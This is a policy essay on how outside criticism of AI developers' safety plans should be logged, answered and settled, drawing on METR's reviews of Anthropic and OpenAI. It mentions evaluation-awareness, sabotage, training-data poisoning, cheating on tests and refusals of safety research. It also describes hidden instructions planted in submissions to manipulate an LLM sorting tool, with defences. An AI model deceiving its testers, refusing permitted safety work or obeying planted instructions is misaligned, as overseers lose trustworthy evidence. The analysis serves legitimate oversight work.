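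Politics could also explain some of the changes. In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US government later wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. The law also limited the chairs, because a code that explains the Act's duties cannot add new ones. If a company pointed out a real conflict with the Act, the chairs were right to accept its objection.

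The leaked papers also show only part of how successful the companies were. Measuring that success would require knowing how many of their requests the chairs accepted and refused, and how the chairs treated similar requests from other participants. Even a high acceptance rate would not prove undue influence, since developers may have written better comments. But if the responses and the chairs' reasons were in one public docket, readers could judge the arguments for themselves. Researchers can request documents under EU law, but if the answer arrives after the text is final, it is too late for participants to rebut a claim.

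Companies also had power over the drafters because they could refuse to sign, and a docket would still not capture that. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would stay out without significant changes. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give the companies "enough to get them to sign". Such a threat works without any argument about safety, and a company can make it in a private meeting or in the press. Meta did not sign in the end, so the concessions did not win over every developer. Publishing full minutes of the developers' workshops would have done more to expose this pressure than publishing the survey responses.

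### Since the code took effect

The AI Office promised that, until fines became possible in August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The European Commission's questions and answers on the code, updated in July 2026, set out this timetable but do not assess any signatory's framework. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell whether the AI Office considers the frameworks adequate, or whether the duties that remained in the final code have made developers more careful.

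The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years, so the first review should come by mid-2027. It may propose a "streamlined" procedure for updates. A shorter procedure would suit a technology that changes quickly, but it would favour companies with staff ready to respond at short notice. The office could reduce that advantage by publishing comments after each deadline and sharing the minutes of developers' workshops while others still have time to reply.

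## How should submitted criticism be sorted, answered and closed?

People who commented on the EU code often could not tell whether the chairs had rejected a criticism or not yet reached it. American agencies have a legal duty meant to prevent this. Standards bodies and a few AI companies have also recorded what happened to each criticism, although no law requires the companies to do so.

### The duty to respond in American law

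In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court said that a US federal agency making a rule must "consider and respond to significant comments", though the statute itself mentions only considering them. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, explains that courts had for decades treated a missing answer as a sign of poor reasoning, and that *Perez* turned answering into a procedural duty. Requiring a written reply is a practical way to make officials read the comment, because an agency can't satisfy the duty by announcing that it considered everything.

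Courts usually call a comment significant if it is relevant and would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted it. Agencies may ignore comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long document. A similar test suits safety plans. A criticism is material when, if correct, it would change the plan's conclusion or a decision based on it.

Such tests leave room for disagreement. Levin describes two appeals courts that considered the same comment from a land conservation group on a tax rule about donated land. One court held that the Treasury had answered the comment too briefly, while the other held that it was too vague to need an answer.

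Legal challenges claiming that an agency left a comment unanswered usually fail, the law professor Michael Herz wrote in a survey of cases from the early 2000s. In one case, an agency had lost four people's comments, and the court excused the error because others had raised the same points. This result is sensible because the agency's duty is to answer arguments, not each person who makes them.

A successful challenge can, however, stop a major rule, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). The case concerned a plan to cut ozone pollution that drifts between states. The agency had worked out which controls were cost-effective by assuming that 23 states would take part. Commenters warned that it would need to redo the analysis if some states dropped out. The agency responded by adding a clause that kept the rule in force for the remaining states.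 Twelve states then dropped out, and they accounted for more than 70% of the emissions the plan was meant to address.

The justices voted five to four to suspend the rule for the challengers while the case continued. The clause proved that the agency knew about the problem, but the majority wrote that "awareness is not itself an explanation". The agency published a fuller explanation after the hearing, but the majority refused to consider it because the law limits judges to the reasons an agency gave when it issued the rule. A developer that answers its critics only after releasing a model would fail the same test.

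The dissenters thought only one comment had raised the objection, that it had done so ambiguously, and that the alleged error probably hadn't affected the rule. Critics of the decision worry that opponents can use a small gap in an explanation to block a needed rule. Levin accepts that the duty slows agencies down, and cites researchers who argue that well-funded groups can bombard an agency with comments for strategic advantage. But the duty is more efficient than making an agency discuss a fixed checklist of topics, because commenters have a strong incentive to point out the issues that need attention.

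None of this applies to a company's own safety plan, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind the duty, covers federal agencies (Garvey, 2017, *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review*). An AI developer can therefore publish a framework, receive serious criticism and not respond. It could promise to answer material criticism, but outsiders would need a way to check whether it had kept the promise.

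### Comment tables

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses a simple table to sort and answer comments on draft standards. Commenters fill in one row per comment. They identify the passage, classify the comment as general, technical or editorial, explain it, and can propose new wording. They leave the last column blank so that the secretariat managing the draft can record the decision on each comment.

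An empty cell in the last column makes a missing answer obvious. Asking for a proposed change also makes critics work out what would satisfy them, although a critic can be right that a test is flawed without knowing how to fix it. The classification separates spelling mistakes from technical errors, but it does not separate technical errors that would invalidate the whole document from those that hardly matter, so a safety review also needs to grade comments by severity.

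### How METR handled the Opus 4.6 review

METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 is the most detailed public example of criticism of a safety plan going through such a process. The process took three weeks, starting on 11 February 2026, when Anthropic gave a small METR team the draft report. The reviewers could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and in comments on the document. They asked for clarification on more than two dozen points, some of which took several exchanges, and sent a draft of their review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. The next day, METR submitted reviews of both versions for Anthropic's approval, which Anthropic could withhold.

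METR labelled each issue by kind, according to whether the reasoning was weak or the information inadequate, and then by severity:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion |
| Significant | Creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but does not affect the key conclusion |
| Critical | Likely to affect the key conclusion |

The review of the original report listed eight significant issues, 15 minor ones and no critical ones. METR had closed three more through private correspondence. After Anthropic's revision, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones and one of the three it had closed privately.

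That last issue shows how a private answer can become public. Anthropic had tested whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it. The company warned that it had failed to draw out the model's full ability, but did not report the model's score. METR asked for the score, learned privately that it was low, and dropped the issue. Anthropic then added information to the revised report, and METR deleted the entry.

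The other two private answers do not appear in the report. METR told readers one of them, that the model generally reasons openly about cheating on a certain test. For the other, about refusals of safety research tasks, METR said only that it accepted Anthropic's explanation.

Anthropic could have resolved all eight of the other removed issues by changing the text. For example, METR had complained that Anthropic did not explain why ordinary data would make it hard for a model to poison training data. METR reprinted the removed criticisms in full but did not describe the change that resolved each one. Its two main objections remained after the revision, and changing the text could not have resolved them. They were that Anthropic had not examined whether the model could tell it was being tested, and that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

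METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original version. This makes sense because the original shows how well Anthropic argued before outsiders told it what was wrong. METR also promised to publish an updated review if changes in the final public report materially affected its opinions.

The grade depends on whether the conclusion is likely to be true, so a plan with a bad argument can avoid the worst grade if its conclusion is right. METR's later *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged the report's evidence inadequate to support its conclusion, yet recorded no critical issues. METR agreed with the conclusion because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the model's months in public use without reports of it automating an important field of research. Reviewers could give a separate grade for whether the plan supports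 its conclusion without outside evidence.

### A criticism about presentation

Anthropic based its judgement that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The sabotage report said that "0 of 16" believed the model could do so within three months, given better tools. METR pointed out that three respondents had originally called this likely and two had thought it already possible. These respondents changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up with them.

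This criticism concerns how Anthropic presented the result. Readers who see "0 of 16" will assume that everyone agreed from the start, and won't know to ask what changed the minds of the five people who first disagreed. METR graded the issue minor. It also worried that the follow-up had put pressure on the five, but after receiving summaries of those conversations, it saw no reason to think the pressure had been strong. Anthropic could have fixed the presentation with one extra sentence, since it had already published the original answers elsewhere. The issue was still open in METR's review of the revised report.

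When METR read the survey questions, it found another problem. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50%", so the "0 of 16" could include people who saw a 45% chance that the model could replace a researcher. Anthropic would need a new survey to answer that criticism. An issue log should record whether each criticism concerns the wording or the underlying evidence, because correcting a sentence resolves only the first kind.

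METR also removed two issues when it updated this later review, because it expected Anthropic to edit the report. One of the expected edits was adding the word "modest" to a description of the better tools. METR disclosed that it was relying on expected edits, but a safer rule would be to leave such issues open until the new text appears.

### What OpenAI did with METR's recommendations

OpenAI's 2025 gpt-oss review shows the developer's side more fully, because both the company and a reviewer published accounts of what happened to the recommendations. Before retraining gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, OpenAI showed outsiders its method and early results from another of its models, o4-mini, and asked for criticism. It accepted only recommendations about catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days. This kept the advice practical but excluded any flaw that would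 take a month to fix.

METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten experts on the other three biology tests, so ProtocolQA seemed especially important in deciding whether a model counted as dangerous.

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did, according to METR | METR's verdict |
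|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable results | Fixed faults that had inflated scores and retested all models | Implemented |
| Retrain the model on material more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures containing deliberate errors | Implemented |
| Show how biology and hacking scores change with more computing effort | Published this for one test | Implemented |
| State what skills, data and computing power a low-resource attacker would have | Defined the attacker in its paper | Implemented |
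| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse, and described the training | Implemented |
| Publish clear criteria for "High" capability, and justify them | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish the criteria | Partially addressed |

The last recommendation is arguably the most important, because readers need to know a danger threshold to judge whether a model stayed below it. METR raised it again after reading the published paper. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but did not share them or its reasons for choosing them. Yet OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the recommendation as implemented. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. This recommendation probably explains the difference.

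OpenAI received 22 recommendations from its outside reviewers and acted on 11. It published reasons for rejecting three urgent ones. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI answered that the test provided a safety signal it could not get elsewhere. It declined to give the model several attempts at every test and use the best because it expected little extra gain. It also declined to run a comparison of refusals because it thought the results would reveal little. These are proper answers because a critic can dispute them. OpenAI did not publicly explain why it rejected the other eight recommendations, although METR says it received reasons for those of its recommendations that OpenAI did not adopt.

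### Tying a criticism to a step

A complaint that a plan is "too optimistic" is hard to answer, and developers can easily dismiss it. A defeater, which is an objection to a specific step in the plan's argument, is much easier to deal with. The critic may argue that a claim is false, that the evidence for it is unreliable, or that the evidence is sound but does not support the claim. The developer can then disprove the defeater, find better evidence or make a weaker claim.

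METR did not use the word in its sabotage review but worked in much the same way, usually quoting the sentence it disputed. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, based partly on artificial scenarios that might tempt a badly motivated model to misbehave. METR objected that the model might recognise the scenarios as artificial and behave well for that reason. If so, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

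Readers can then see which parts of the case the objection affects. Anthropic had considered eight ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe. METR concluded that the objection weakened the case on three of them, including poisoning the training data of later models, because Anthropic relied on the tests for those three. METR rated the argument on the other five as sufficient, so it still agreed that the overall risk was very low, despite being uncertain about the claim it had disputed.

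Some good criticism is about a step that the developer left out. For example, METR thought Anthropic should have stated an assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, since Claude might have more chances for sabotage at a company with weaker safeguards. A log should therefore accept criticism of "a missing step", or critics will have nowhere to report the omissions that a developer is least likely to notice.

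### One criticism from submission to closure

Suppose a developer argues that its model can't guide an amateur through dangerous laboratory work, because it scored 22% on a test where experts average 40%. A biologist notices that the model couldn't search the web during the test, although it will be able to when customers use it. The issue log might read as follows.

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The organiser opens issue 14. It attacks step 3 of the argument, "a low score shows low ability" |
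| 5 March | The reviewer grades it critical, because the plan has no other evidence for step 3. The condition for closing it is a repeat of the test with web search |
| 12 March | The developer adds a sentence admitting that the test excluded web search. The reviewer keeps the issue open |
| 26 March | The developer repeats the test with web search, and the score rises to 33% |
| 30 March | The developer puts the new score in the plan. The biologist has no further objection, and the reviewer closes the issue as "answered with new evidence" |

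The plan's conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin, and anyone reading the log can see why. If the new score had been 45%, the reviewer could have closed the issue only after the developer withdrew the claim or found other grounds for it.

The order of the entries is important. The reviewer set the condition for closure before seeing the developer's reply, which made it harder for the developer to offer something easier instead. The developer could argue about the grade but did not set it. The biologist could object before the issue closed, so the reviewer could not misread the criticism and then declare it answered.

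### How a developer could game the replies

In the entry for 12 March, only the wording changed. Developers could often do the same with real plans. METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. Describing the 10% figure more clearly would have made Anthropic's report more accurate without making its staff any safer. A log can prevent confusion by recording whether each reply changed the text, the evidence or the company's practice. When a developer promises to change its practice, someone has to check later that it did.

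Readers also need to see the old text beside the new. OpenAI considers drafts confidential, so it asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss paper. METR says the removal did not change its conclusions, but without the draft, readers can't easily tell a real correction from a deletion.

Closing an issue in private is sometimes reasonable, since the answer may contain a real secret. The log should still include the original criticism, its grade, a note that the answer was private, and as full a summary of the answer as possible. A critical issue should close only after the reviewer is satisfied and another qualified person has read the answer.

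A developer can also draw attention away from serious issues by fixing dozens of trivial ones and advertising the total. Anthropic's revision reduced METR's list of open issues from 23 to 15, but both main objections remained. METR described this accurately, but a company could easily present similar figures as evidence that it had dealt with most of the criticism. Totals should therefore be given separately for each grade, with the unresolved critical and significant issues at the top.

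Critics can also game the process by overwhelming a developer with minor points. To limit this, the organiser can ask each submitter to rank their criticisms, then require individual replies only to material ones and let the developer answer the rest in groups. Whoever decides which criticisms are material has a lot of power, so a submitter should be able to appeal once to someone else.

### Sorting by machine

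Language models can now do much of the sorting. The British government has built a tool called Consult for its public consultations. According to *Consult*, published by the UK's technology department (DSIT), the tool first estimates whether each response agrees with a proposal. It then generates a list of topics, merges similar ones, rewords them neutrally and matches each response to the topics it mentions.

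The Scottish Government was the first to use it on a live consultation, about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. More than 2,000 people had responded. According to the UK government, officials checked and refined the topics before the tool sorted the responses, and they also reviewed every response by hand because this was a first attempt.

French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) found that Consult and the expert reviewers ranked the topics almost identically by how often they came up. Consult had an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1 for matching individual responses to topics. F1 combines the share of the tool's matches that were correct with the share of all correct matches that it found. If both shares were 76%, about a quarter of its matches would be wrong and it would miss about a quarter of the right ones. Some of these apparent errors may be matters of opinion, since human reviewers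 also disagree about where a response belongs.

That is good enough to learn which topics people care about, because many of the errors cancel out in the totals. It is much less reassuring for a safety review, where the most valuable comment may be one that nobody else made. Merging similar topics is also risky, because a precise point about a missing web search could end up under "concerns about testing" with 400 vague complaints. A model sorting criticism of a safety plan should instead match each comment to the step of the plan it criticizes, and send any comment it can't match to a person.

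Submitters may also try to manipulate the model by hiding instructions in a document, in text that the model will read but a human won't see. These could tell the model to rate the submission as important or to dismiss opposing ones. Organisers can reduce this danger by converting submissions to plain visible text and having the model read each one separately, so that a hidden instruction cannot affect how it treats the others. They should also not let the model delete comments or close issues. The developer should not run the sorting, since it could instruct the model to favour the plan.

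People can check the model's sorting by reading a random sample of the comments it labeled immaterial. Suppose it labels 1,900 comments immaterial, and 19 of them are material. A sample of 100 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of the 19, and a sample of 300 has about a 96% chance. Finding one would be a reason to read the rest. But if the model has mislabeled only one material comment, a sample of 300 has only a 16% chance of including it.

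Having people check a sample of the comments a model has sorted can show that the model sorts badly, but it is unlikely to catch a single crucial comment that was misclassified. The person who wrote the comment is most likely to notice that mistake, so each submitter should see how the model classified their criticism and be able to ask for a human to read it. If a draft attracts only a few hundred comments, the organiser can have someone read them all. At five minutes each, 300 comments would take 25 hours.

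## What should happen when reviewers and developers disagree?

An issue log can record that a reviewer and a developer still disagree, but somebody must then decide what happens to the plan. Who should decide depends on what they disagree about. In the case of the developer whose model scored 33% on a laboratory test where experts average 40%, the two sides may disagree about a fact, such as whether the model could search the web during the test. They may accept the score but disagree about whether it is good enough evidence that the model can't guide an amateur. Or they may agree that there is a 1% chance that the model can guide an amateur, but disagree about whether that risk is acceptable.

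Checking the records or repeating the test can usually settle a dispute over facts. Someone independent who can do either should make the final decision, because the developer has a stake in how people interpret the evidence.

People who understand the tests and gain nothing from the answer should decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Ideally, they would apply a standard that both sides had accepted before seeing the results. No such standard exists for the danger that humans lose control of AI. Cotra warned in September 2026 that talk of "verifying" safety claims was premature, because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Experts must therefore rely much more on personal judgement.

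Elected governments, and regulators acting under their laws, have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. Expertise gives nobody a special right to make that decision. Companies in other industries also impose risks on the public, but mostly within legal limits. Lawmakers have set hardly any such limits for frontier AI. Until they do, reviewers can at least hold a developer to its own published limit.

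Some disagreements don't need settling because they don't affect whether the plan passes. Suppose the limit is a 5% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If the developer estimates 1% and the reviewer estimates 4%, the plan passes either way. If the limit were 2%, the outcome would depend on whose estimate was right.

### A conclusion that METR accepted on other evidence

In May, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The review contains disputes over both facts and evidence. The section deals with the danger that AI could take over scientific work, including building better AI. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 doing this was very low.

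The factual dispute concerned Anthropic's claim that none of the 16 staff it surveyed believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five people it had followed up with had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing response as a no. METR thought it more accurate to say that one person had not answered directly and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. It rated the issue significant, then removed it from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. Anthropic's own records settled the dispute, but METR knew about the missing answer only because Anthropic had disclosed it.

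The dispute over evidence was harder to settle. METR thought the survey could not show that dangerous abilities were very unlikely, because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Staff read in the opening lines that the survey would help rule a danger level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

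The argument also lacked two steps. Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for automation in other sciences, but did not argue that AI research would be automated first. It also assumed that the danger begins when AI can do the whole job of AI research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress enormously by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction.

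METR gave a separate verdict on each claim. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in key fields, but was "uncertain" whether that was enough to call the risk low. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the model's months in public use. If METR had only had the report, it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion.

Anthropic was therefore probably right about the risk, but it had not shown this. Someone judging the plan to decide on a release should care more about what Anthropic had shown than about whether it was right, because a regulator deciding in February could not have relied on the months of public use that followed the release.

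Neither METR nor Anthropic discussed whether a very low risk of catastrophe was low enough. Their agreement does not settle that question for the people exposed to the risk.

### Had AI doubled the pace of progress?

The dispute that became public in November 2026 concerned a threshold in Anthropic's policy for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July version as requiring two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects improvement in its models at twice the rate of the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

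Anthropic's public report in August put the effect of AI below a factor of two, while the private version stated this less confidently. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its private estimate, just below two, was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in that report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

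In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The two sides were mostly looking at the same numbers. The measurement is too imprecise for the gap between 1.97 and 2 to mean much. METR later measured a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark index, and uncertainty in the models' scores alone gave a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had crossed the threshold if two only has to be plausible, but not if the best estimate has to be at least two. The plausibility standard suits an early warning better, because a company that waits for certainty will act late. But it will also cause more false alarms, and the company has to pay for precautions each time.

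Two other choices affect the answer:

- **The baseline.** Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest earlier period, while METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger.
- **The share due to AI.** METR's subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. If progress had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. A strict reader could say that this misses the threshold. On Cotra's reading it is enough that overall progress has doubled and AI is plausibly the reason.

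Anthropic changed its public position in two steps, one before METR's publication and one after. On 2 November, it said in a filing for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). METR published its review and its assessment on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing again to say that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

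These dates do not show that METR changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic had already made most of the change on 2 November, but it must have seen METR's findings before the public did, because it had the right to redact the text. It also had another reason to update its filing, since a company selling shares must tell investors about important risks.

Anthropic also did not accept METR's claim about the July models. Its policy counts expected acceleration, so it could declare the threshold met without saying whether or when existing models had crossed it. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own but the size of the speed-up was hard to determine. Outsiders can't settle the matter either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

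### Seven ways to settle a dispute

**The developer decides and gives reasons.** Most disputes over AI safety plans end this way, as when OpenAI rejected half of the recommendations on gpt-oss. This method is fast, and the people deciding know the system. Publishing the reasons gives critics something to answer, but they can't overrule the developer, however good their answer is. In both August and November, Anthropic itself judged whether it had met its threshold.

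**A separate board or trust decides.** Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the clearest example in AI. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as an independent body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers.

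The Trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Requiring the trustees to give a written decision on every unresolved critical issue would at least make it obvious when they had stayed out of a dispute.

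**A regulator decides.** A regulator has the legal authority to decide how much risk is acceptable, but it can still misjudge the evidence. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Ten of its eleven outside advisers had voted that the most favourable trial was not enough evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The agency relied on the drug's ability to clear a protein from the brain, which it thought was reasonably likely to help patients. The manufacturer dropped the drug in 2024. The advisers had voted in public, so people could at least see that the agency had gone against their advice.

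**Both sides agree on a test in advance.** They write down which result would change their minds, then run it. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, reported trying this with 22 people who disagreed about AI. One group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, the other at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. The answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap.

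That was an unusually broad disagreement. A test should work better on a narrow question, such as whether web search raises a model's score. The parties must also not change the test once they have agreed on it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the company's policy changes since the previous report. Such a change may well be an improvement, but the company should also report the result under the old threshold so that readers can see whether the change affected the verdict.

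**The decision stands, but dissenters publish their reasons.** Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel of colleagues examines. The dissenter can propose candidates for one seat on the panel. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until the agency was sure the reactors could survive earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected the argument in 2014 and published the file later that year, after the Associated Press reported on the dispute.

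Outsiders could then compare both sides' reasoning, which they cannot do when an organisation reports only its final view. But the agency was judging criticism of itself, and the plant kept running throughout. Publishing a dissent informs other people but does not give the dissenter power to stop the decision.

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a **science court**, in which scientists on each side would argue their case and cross-examine their opponents before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. The panel would rule only on facts and leave questions of value to politicians. Cross-examination could expose a weak test quickly, but facts and values are hard to separate. In 1977 Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, suggested a science court for a dispute between farmers and power companies over a high-voltage line. The two sides never agreed on its terms, the court never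 sat, and the companies built the line.

**Experts give separate estimates, and an organiser combines them.** The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in which experts first estimate ranges for quantities the organiser already knows. Experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow enough to be useful then get more weight on the questions the organiser needs answered. Since the volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat became active in 1995, scientists have used the method to advise the government on the chances of dangerous eruptions.

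Expert elicitation can show how uncertain a group is without forcing it to agree. However, to check how well each expert predicts, the organiser needs practice questions that resemble the real one. The organiser could ask experts to predict test scores for unreleased models, but nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes to draw other questions from. An expert who predicts test scores well may be no better than others at predicting sabotage.

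Published dissent is the easiest of the seven methods to add to reviews of AI safety plans, because it needs no new institution and works with any decision maker. Agreed tests and elicitation are worth the extra effort when resolving a dispute about evidence would change the decision. Of the seven, only a decision by a regulator gives anyone the authority to accept a large risk on the public's behalf.

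### How consistent are experts?

Asking another expert to break a tie helps less than one might expect. In 2014, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS sent 166 submitted papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 26% of the papers. If both committees had accepted papers at random, at the conference's usual rate of about 22.5%, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

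The result looks worse when only accepted papers are counted, because each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Those papers made up about 13% of the total in each case. The organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, later attributed about half of the variation in reviewers' scores to personal taste. Accepted papers with higher scores did not tend to get more citations.

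The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23%, and each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Decisions were about as consistent as before, even though the conference had grown enormously.

Reviewers of safety plans might agree with each other more often than conference reviewers do. A conference chooses among many decent papers, and its reviewers disagree mostly about those near the cut-off. Safety reviewers have no quota to fill, and they can spend months on one plan instead of a few hours. Nobody has tested this prediction by sending the same plan to two independent teams.

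A larger panel helps if its members make different mistakes. If each expert has a 75% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, the majority on a panel of three would be right about 84% of the time, and on a panel of five about 90%. Adding experts with the same blind spots would improve accuracy less. A panel should therefore include people from different fields, and they should write down their views before meeting.

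A panel should also publish how its members split. Brinsa reports that most, but not all, of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that a rate of 1.3 or three times the old one would not have surprised the team. Readers who know this can tell that a figure of 1.97 should not decide anything by itself.

### What holds while a dispute is open?

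Somebody has to decide whether the developer may go ahead during the dispute. American chemical regulation has tried both default approval, which lets a company proceed unless someone stops it in time, and default delay, which makes it wait until the dispute is over.

From 1976, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless the agency acted. The law did not require the company to test the chemical first, and any evidence of harm the company supplied could only help the agency stop it. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. In 2016 Congress changed the law so that a company must wait for the EPA's decision, which gave companies a reason to supply evidence. The GAO found in 2023 that the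 EPA had typically finished fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days.

AI developers can currently release a model without waiting for reviewers to approve it, and reviewers often finish too late to affect the release. METR published its opinion of the July models almost four months after the date its review covered. A developer can exploit this arrangement by sharing little, answering slowly and disputing every grade, because its product stays in use the whole time.

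Making developers wait until objections are resolved rewards different tactics. If anyone may object and each objection takes 30 days to resolve, a rival can hold up a competitor for about a year by filing twelve objections one after another. A campaigner could refuse to close a minor issue until the developer makes an unrelated concession. Reviewers might also be too cautious, because people are much more likely to blame them for allowing a disaster than for delaying a benefit. A developer under this pressure may stop looking for problems, or accept a pointless change to end the argument.

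A narrower hold would avoid much of this. Only an unresolved critical issue would stop a release, and a second independent reviewer would have to confirm within a few days that the issue was critical. All objections would be due on the same date, so nobody could prolong the review by filing them one at a time. The review would have a deadline, but the countdown would pause whenever the developer owed the reviewers evidence, so the developer could not use up the time by stalling.

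If reviewers and the developer still disagree at the deadline, the default should depend on how easily the developer could reverse the release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, so it might offer the model to a limited group of customers, with extra monitoring, while the argument continues. If the release would let people download the model, the developer should wait, because it can't recall their copies. Even a limited release can cause harm that withdrawing the model won't undo, so it would be a poor compromise when the disagreement is about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

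## Should experts employed or paid by AI companies take part?

Few people understand frontier models well enough to judge a dispute about evidence and also have nothing to gain from the outcome. Anthropic wants its external reviewers to know how safety tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its trainers' goals. People mostly learn this by working closely with the newest models, so those who know the most about it tend to work for AI companies, own shares in them or hope to join one.

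Drug regulators have a similar problem. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally wanted the same leading experts for its advisory committees that drug companies wanted for their research.

### Ties that could bend a verdict

A conflict of interest is a financial or personal tie that gives a reviewer a stake in the verdict. It can make a reviewer too harsh as well as too lenient.

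| Tie | How it could affect the verdict |
|---|---|
| Salary | An employee who reports a serious flaw may lose a promotion or a job |
| Shares | A finding that delays a product may make them worth less |
| Research grants | A scientist may avoid offending a funder before asking for a renewal |
| Free computing credits | The company can stop giving them, which could end the reviewer's other research |
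| A possible future job | The reviewer may want to impress the developer's managers |
| Friendship | The reviewer may accept a friend's assurance without checking it |
| Public commitment to a view | A change of mind may cost the reviewer reputation or allies |
| Employment by a rival | The reviewer's employer gains if the product is late, but may also want to protect a weak test that both companies use |

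Removing one tie to an AI company can leave others in place. An employee who is paid only in cash, without shares, may still worry about losing their salary, and one who has pledged their shares to charity may still want the share price to rise so that the charity gets more.

Reviewers' publicly stated positions need different treatment from their financial interests. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter of advice to the FDA, discusses "intellectual bias" separately from financial conflicts. A reviewer can remove a financial conflict by selling shares, but there is no similar remedy for having an opinion, and anyone who has studied AI risk for years will probably have formed one. An organiser can choose reviewers with different views and ask each to write down before the review what evidence would change their mind.

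### The case for each side

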